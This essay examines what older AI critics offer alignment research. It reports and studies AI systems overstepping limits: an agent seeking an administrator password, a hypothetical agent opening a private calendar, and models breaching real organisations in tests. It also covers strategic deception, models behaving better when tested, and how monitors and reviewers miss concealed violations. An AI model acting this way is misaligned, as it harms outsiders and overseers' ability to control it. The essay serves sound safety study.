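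None of these tests measures understanding in the sense that Collins cares about, but that matters less to the question of danger than he might think. A model that can work for a day without losing track of its task can misuse a company's passwords whether or not it understands what a company is. Collins and Thorne say they are not inclined to explore whether the models really understand, which is reasonable for sociologists of knowledge. But their scepticism about the models' intelligence is then no reason to expect the models to behave safely.

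Collins and his colleagues extended this work in June 2026 with a list of 13 kinds of failure, each with an example. They trace all 13 to one main cause, the sources of a model's information. Three kinds involve a model's failure to reflect on its own answers, four involve how it deals with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The list should help anyone who relies on a model's answers, but a classification based on sources of information can hardly account for a model that is well informed and pursues the wrong goal.

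### What the critics lacked

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Some instrumental goals, such as getting money, information or computing power, or not being switched off, help with almost any other goal. Suppose an office agent receives ten equally common kinds of task. It can complete three kinds with its normal permissions and nine with an administrator's password, so having the password raises its chance of completing the next task from 30 to 90 per cent. If the agent can get the password during training and nobody penalises this, training that rewards completed tasks will tend to reinforce getting it. This can happen even if the designers didn't want the agent to seek power and never thought of the password.

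The critics' arguments about incomplete instructions don't lead to this result. Suchman's copier and Collins's baking machine could misread a situation or apply the wrong standard, but neither would have done its task better with more authority than its owners gave it. An extra clause in the instructions might deal with the password but not with the general tendency to acquire authority, because another permission or another machine could serve the same purpose.

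The critics also didn't describe strategic deception, in which a system gives people a false belief because the belief serves its purposes. They wrote a good deal about false beliefs. ELIZA's users thought it understood them, and the copier's users thought they had followed its instructions. In both cases the people misled themselves, with some help from a designer. A system that hides a forbidden shortcut to avoid being stopped, or a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, needs a different explanation.

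Both problems get worse as agents become more competent. An incompetent agent that wants the password will probably fail to get it, and one that lies is easy to catch.

The critics can't be excused on the grounds that nobody had yet thought of dangerous capabilities. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed a program that had learned to beat its programmer at draughts. He concluded that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. He warned that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Wiener's argument combined a faulty objective, a competent machine and weak oversight 25 years before Smith and Suchman wrote about two of the three.

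The statistician I. J. Good went further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design still better machines. It would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He didn't explain how to ensure this. Neither he nor Wiener worked out a theory of instrumental goals or deception, but both asked what would happen if machines became very capable.

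The critics understandably left that question alone. By the 1980s, AI researchers had been promising thinking machines for decades, and someone who had watched office workers struggle with a photocopier might well find Good's machine irrelevant. The ideas were already in print, but the critics neglected them because of what they had chosen to study and what they believed about it.

### Old gaps in capable agents

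The critics' defenders can answer that the critics could be right about what was missing from machines' instructions even if they were wrong about how capable machines would become. An omission is still there even if the person who pointed it out was sure that machines would never become capable enough for it to matter.

This defence works better for some critics than for others. Smith argued that every model of the world leaves something out, whether a person or a computer uses it. His argument doesn't depend on machines being weak, so it still holds as they improve. Collins thought machines lacked certain abilities because they stood outside society, and he based his predictions about their limits on the same premise. When models became fluent without joining society, this weakened both his predictions and his explanation. Dreyfus's argument about the need for a body has a similar problem.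 Suchman's case is mixed. Her general point about the meaning of instructions doesn't depend on machines being weak, but much of what went wrong at the copier happened because that machine was.

The defenders can also point out that weak systems have come close to doing terrible harm. Smith describes how an operator mistakenly loaded a training tape, which simulated a full-scale Soviet attack, onto a computer in the American warning system. By chance, the main computer developed a problem and this one automatically took over. For some tense moments, people mistook the simulation for a real attack. Nothing in the system distinguished an exercise from an attack, but the computer could only report missiles, and people had time to doubt its report.

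A similar confusion in the other direction led to real break-ins in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some of them as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The package was on PyPI, a public library where programmers download Python code.

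Smith would have recognized this gap. The people who set up the tests had an incomplete picture of what the models could reach. Neither deception nor a desire for power is needed to explain what followed. A model told to break into computers, in a test with no working boundary, can harm outsiders simply by being good at the task. An agent from 1990, or probably even from 2023, would have made a few useless attempts in the same faulty test and stopped, and the people running it might never have learned that the boundary was missing.

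## What alignment research could still use

Some alignment researchers have taken up the critics' ideas, and others have reached similar conclusions without citing them. The critics' methods have received less attention. Suchman, Forsythe and Agre each had a way of finding what a system's builders had overlooked, and these methods might work on systems the critics never expected.

### Dreyfus and Agre in "Hard Choices"

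In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe and colleagues treat Dreyfus as a critic whose advice the field has partly followed. They think reinforcement learning fits his account of intelligence because the system learns to act by interacting with its surroundings. They conclude that the question is "no longer what computers can or cannot do" but how developers should build systems that support what people value.

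Their other main source is science and technology studies, where scholars have argued for more than four decades that every technology is political. Any design favours some people's interests over others', so everyone a system affects should have a continuing say in it.

Dobbe and colleagues consider words such as "safe" vague in the way that "heap" is vague. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no particular grain seems to end the heap. They discuss three views of the cut-off. The first is that an exact cut-off exists but nobody has found it, an assumption they see behind attempts to infer what people want from their behaviour. The second is that no single cut-off is right, which they connect with critics who reject any system that imposes one scheme of values on everybody. The third is that the cut-off is whatever a community agrees on, which they link to work on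 measuring fairness between groups. They think each view handles only part of the problem.

They also separate uncertainty from indeterminacy. Suppose a city wants an AI system to control its traffic lights. The number of people who cross at a junction may be uncertain, but the system can count them. If nobody has settled how many seconds of pedestrians' time are worth a minute's delay to a bus, the answer is indeterminate, and counting won't supply it. Somebody has to decide, and the pedestrians may reasonably want to be involved.

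The philosopher Ruth Chang calls some decisions of this kind hard choices. In a hard choice, the options are "on a par", which means they matter to a similar degree, but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Chang was writing about one person's decisions, and Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power.

They ask developers to change four parts of their work. Before building anything, developers should agree with the people affected on what the system is for and who gets to decide. They should then discuss what the system will represent, since traffic lights that detect only vehicles can't give a wheelchair user more time to cross. When they choose what to optimise, they should check how the system behaves on real streets as well as whether it meets its specification. Once the system is running, people need to be able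 to stop using it or object to it effectively. An objection can send developers back to an earlier stage, and they should always keep open the option of not building the system.

The check on real streets repeats Smith's argument about correctness. The paper doesn't cite Smith, Suchman, Collins or Forsythe, but it openly continues the work of Agre and Dreyfus.

Dobbe and colleagues describe their framework as preliminary and report no trial of it. They admit that including more people makes a decision harder to reach, but their answer, "solidarity", doesn't tell a developer when to stop consulting. Channels for objection also work only if people notice that something has gone wrong, so they can't help a manager until she discovers that her agent has broken a rule she forgot to mention.

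### What 281 papers left undefined

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, surveyed how language technology researchers decide what AI behaviour is socially desirable. They started with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of such research. Keyword searches and automatic sorting left 790 papers. Three people read their titles and abstracts, and the final set contained 281 papers on the social side of alignment in text.

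The readers labelled the behaviour each paper was trying to produce, and their most common label was "underspecified". The largest group, 75 papers, treated alignment as combining and optimising people's preferences. These papers generally used preference ratings as a proxy for values, morals and norms, with little explanation of how the ratings related to them. Across the survey, researchers often did not specify whose judgements counted. Safety researchers frequently took their standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suited the new system's users.

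Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers who measure preferences avoid the term "human values" unless they can justify inferring values from preferences. This improvement would take little effort. They also want researchers to state whose judgements they collected, how they handled disagreement and how far the results apply.

The survey covers English-language papers from one research community. Dönmez and Falenska closely read all 66 papers in the groups about values, morality and culture, but only a selection of the rest. Their finding that researchers rarely justify their choices with theory is therefore less secure for work on safety or preferences. They also don't report how many papers lacked a justification.

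The researchers in the survey resemble the engineers who told Forsythe that it was almost obvious what knowledge was. But Dönmez and Falenska do not cite Forsythe, Suchman, Collins, Dreyfus, Agre or Garfinkel. They rely on other sociologists and on psychologists who study values. The earlier work may have influenced them indirectly through a 2019 paper on fairness that draws on science and technology studies, which Dobbe and colleagues also cite. Still, they seem to have reached the earlier critics' complaint mostly independently.

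### Watching raters and overseers at work

A developer could do fieldwork like Forsythe's with a few raters, or with the people who approve an agent's actions. With their consent, an observer would watch several ordinary shifts and note what they read, skip, look up and ask one another. The observer would then ask them to describe the job, and would compare their descriptions with the notes.

Suppose a rater has four minutes to compare two 900-word answers about mixing medicines. At 240 words a minute, she would need seven and a half minutes just to read them. She sincerely tells an interviewer that she looks for accuracy, but an observer sees her read only the first paragraph of each answer and check for a list of sources, without opening any. The developer could then put known errors in the last paragraphs of some test answers and count how many the raters catch. That would show whether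 the problem is common among raters or limited to one who was hurrying.

Researchers have tried the observation part. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies where people labelled images for machine learning. Earlier work had mostly traced biased labels to the annotators' own opinions. Miceli and her colleagues found that clients and managers imposed the categories and that people largely took this for granted. Hiring a more varied group of annotators would not have solved that problem. The fieldwork on the teaching chatbot also revealed the specialists' fatigue, which wouldn't show in finished training examples. Neither project tested whether acting on its findings produced a better model.

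The main objection is that people work differently when someone is watching. A rater who usually skims may read every word with an anthropologist beside her, and one whose pay depends on speed has good reason to hide her shortcuts. Anthropologists try to reduce this problem by staying until people get used to them. Records of how long raters spent on each answer before the observer arrived would provide a partial check.

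### Four columns for an agent's log

The four-column layout of Suchman's photocopier transcripts could help investigators examine an agent's log, especially after a task that seemed to go well. An investigator would interview the user soon after the task, place each event in a column, and look for the first row where the user and the agent began to understand the task differently but the shared middle columns showed no sign of it.

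In this invented example, a manager asks an agent to arrange a meeting with two colleagues and the director. The manager doesn't know that an old permission lets the agent open the director's private calendar.

| What the manager has in mind | What the agent receives | What the manager sees | What the agent does out of her sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will use the team's shared calendars | A request for an hour next week when all four people are free | A reply that it is checking | Lists every calendar it can open, including the private one |
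| It will ask the director's assistant about his week | Nothing more | Nothing new | Opens the private calendar and finds a hospital appointment on Tuesday |
| The assistant must have replied | Her approval | A message that everyone is free on Thursday at two | Rules out Tuesday, proposes Thursday and books it once she approves |

The message about Thursday is true no matter how the agent found the time, so a test that checked only whether everyone could attend would count this as a success. The problem starts in the first row. If the agent had named the calendars it was about to open, the manager could have stopped it. A full report at the end would have come too late to protect the director's privacy.

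Nobody seems to have published a trial of this method on current agents. METR's investigation of the July attack at least shows that logs can reveal an agent's mistaken beliefs.

The fourth column is the weak point when the system is an AI agent. Suchman could fill hers with the design's rationale because her colleagues had written the program and could explain it. Nobody wrote an agent's reasons for opening a calendar, and its own explanation may be incomplete. The investigator should therefore record only the agent's actions and text in that column, without guessing at motives. The user may also remember her expectations differently once she knows what happened.

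### Written codes as aids to judgement

AI companies now write long documents about how their models should behave, and use them in training. Suchman's view of plans as resources suggests a way to write these documents. The company would state the purpose of each provision, collect cases in which following the wording defeats that purpose, and decide for each case whether to change the wording or leave room for judgement. It would keep absolute rules for cases where a mistaken exception could do enormous harm.

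The two best-known codes differ in emphasis. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product with the model, then the user's, then defaults that any of them can change. Many provisions come with examples of better and worse replies. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining reasons and asking the model to weigh them. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Anthropic also wants the model to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight.

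The difference is smaller than it appears. OpenAI also wants its models to consider the intention behind an instruction, and Anthropic has some rules that no argument should override. Neither company treats its code as a complete set of rules.

Anthropic gives an example of how rigid wording can fail. A model that learns always to recommend professional help when someone mentions their feelings will do so even when this doesn't help the person. Anthropic worries that the model might also learn, more generally, that protecting itself matters more than helping.

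In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested how detailed a code of principles needs to be. They trained some models with feedback based on a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalised well from it, but longer lists of principles gave finer control over particular harms. This supports using both general and specific principles, though the experiment is old and tested chatbots rather than agents that can act for hours.

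The usual objection is that judgement is harder to check than obedience. A reviewer can check a log to see whether an agent broke a rule against opening private calendars, but if the agent may open them when the purpose justifies it, the reviewer has to assess the justification. A model could also use a flexible code of conduct to excuse what it had already done, much as people use plans to explain their past actions. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used strategies its task disallowed, and more room for judgement would probably not have helped there.

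### Agre and the word "preference"

*Toward a Critical Technical Practice* partly recounts how Agre (1997) learned to notice his own field's assumptions. Malik and Malik (2022) describe this as a crisis of faith in his discipline. As a student he had become so used to formal methods that he read everything, including philosophy, as a description of some mechanism. He began writing down small episodes from daily life, such as cutlery sliding toward the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes. He named recurring patterns (this one was a "hassle") and soon noticed them in other activities. After a couple of years, he thought AI's concepts had cut researchers off from their own experience.

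Agre observed that technical terms in AI have both an everyday meaning and a formal one. A program that "plans" a shopping trip sounds impressive because people understand "plans" in its everyday sense, but the program's builder has defined the word much more narrowly. Few people notice what the definition leaves out, because the builder still uses the everyday word.

His remedy was for people who build systems to do the criticism themselves. Agre advises a critic who thinks a definition is mistaken to work out what trouble the mistake should cause in practice, then look for that trouble in the technical work. Finding it gives researchers a better problem to work on, but doesn't prove that the whole field is worthless. If the trouble doesn't appear, he suggests asking what might be hiding it. The critic should also consider that the definition may have been fine. Agre thought Collins's work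 on expert systems had the right constructive spirit.

The word "preference" is a good test case. In everyday use, a preference usually has reasons, and it can change after a conversation. People can also decline to choose, or prefer something they think they shouldn't have. The Bradley–Terry formula keeps only the probability that someone picks one output over another, and it places all outputs on a single scale. One output must therefore be better than another, worse or equal, so the formula can't represent two outputs as "on a par", meaning comparable but none of those three.

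If that loss matters, a small improvement should cause trouble. Suppose a man whose father has just died asks an assistant whether to go back to work. The first answer advises taking time off and contains two spelling mistakes. The second advises returning to a routine. The third is the first answer with the spelling corrected. A developer asks 100 people to compare each pair of answers. The votes below are invented, but they seem plausible because correct spelling doesn't settle whether a grieving man should go back to work.

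| Pair of answers | Votes | Formula's best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Time off, corrected, against time off with mistakes | 95 to 5 | 80 to 20 |
| Time off with mistakes, against returning to work | 50 to 50 | 35 to 65 |
| Time off, corrected, against returning to work | 52 to 48 | 67 to 33 |

If the formula were right, the first two rows would determine the third. The uncorrected answer and the advice to return to work would have equal scores, so the corrected answer should win about 95 votes against either. Only 52 people prefer it to the advice to return to work, so the best fit is a compromise that gets every row wrong. It predicts that time off wins by about two to one if the spelling is correct and loses by nearly two to one if it isn't.

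The scores don't record the reasons behind the votes. A developer who found this pattern could ask separate questions about wording and advice, or train the assistant to ask the man what he needs. A real reward model is trained on many more answers, so its errors might be smaller or occur elsewhere. But the test would take little effort, and if the corrected answer did get about 95 votes against returning to work, the criticism would fail in this case.

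Researchers who study choice have known for decades that formulas of this kind work poorly when options are nearly identical. A sceptic could say that Agre's method only leads back to a known technical problem. That is partly fair, although the survey by Dönmez and Falenska suggests that many people who use preferences still don't explain what they think those preferences represent.

Agre's own programs were the first trial of his method, and the results were mixed. One of them, RA, moved toy blocks by improvising, as Pengi did in its video game. He later realised that each block had its name written on it, as though the world came labelled with the program's symbols. Criticism had helped him find a hidden assumption but hadn't stopped him from building it into his alternative.

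Masis, whose study first appeared in 2014, thinks this points to a deeper limit. He credits Agre with exposing AI's philosophical commitments but objects to Agre's attempt to program an idea from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, that a carpenter at work attends to the job and hardly notices the hammer. Masis thinks the open character of human existence is "precisely not amenable to programming". He may be right, but Agre's method still has a more modest use. A developer can use it to learn that a score leaves out people's reasons, even if no better formula would capture everything those people meant.

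### Cost and concealment

Fieldwork is slow, and alignment researchers have a lot of behaviour to examine. If preparing a four-column table for each run took two hours, the 20,160 runs in *AM-Bench* would take 40,320 hours, or about 20 years for one person working full time.

Nobody would prepare that many tables, but a small sample can easily miss rare problems. If a misunderstanding occurs in 10 per cent of sessions, 30 randomly chosen sessions have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one case. That chance falls to about 26 per cent if the misunderstanding occurs in 1 per cent of sessions, and to about 3 per cent if it occurs in 0.1 per cent. Close observation is therefore a reasonable way to discover common problems, but it is poorly suited to finding rare disasters.

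The results are also hard to score. Two observers may notice different things about the same rater, and a company can't easily tell whether this year's fieldwork was better than last year's. Agre was often told that critics should build a system that performs better, and he replied that many useful criticisms would never be published if every paper had to present a working system. This is a fair defence of publishing criticism, but a developer with limited money still needs a reason to act on one criticism before another. Planted errors and tests like the one on spelling can sometimes supply that reason.

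A more serious limit is that none of the four methods can by itself detect a system that hides its aims. Such a system could keep a tidy log, cite the written code correctly and give raters exactly what they like. Watching the raters would reveal nothing wrong with them, and defining "preference" carefully wouldn't show what the system was pursuing.

Even a promising result with a written code leaves this problem open. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason from short written principles against deception before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the training also made models more likely to recognise that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

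Defenders of the old methods can answer that detecting concealment also depends on people. Suppose an automated monitor flags 80 per cent of an agent's hidden violations, but reviewers investigate only a quarter of those flags, so they catch 20 per cent of the violations. Raising the monitor's rate to 95 per cent would increase the share caught to about 24 per cent, while getting reviewers to investigate half of the original flags would increase it to 40 per cent. An observer might find that reviewers dismiss flags because most are false alarms, or because the screen doesn't show what the agent did next. But if the monitor flags nothing, reviewers will have nothing to investigate, and researchers would need evidence from inside the model or from tests the model can't recognise as tests.
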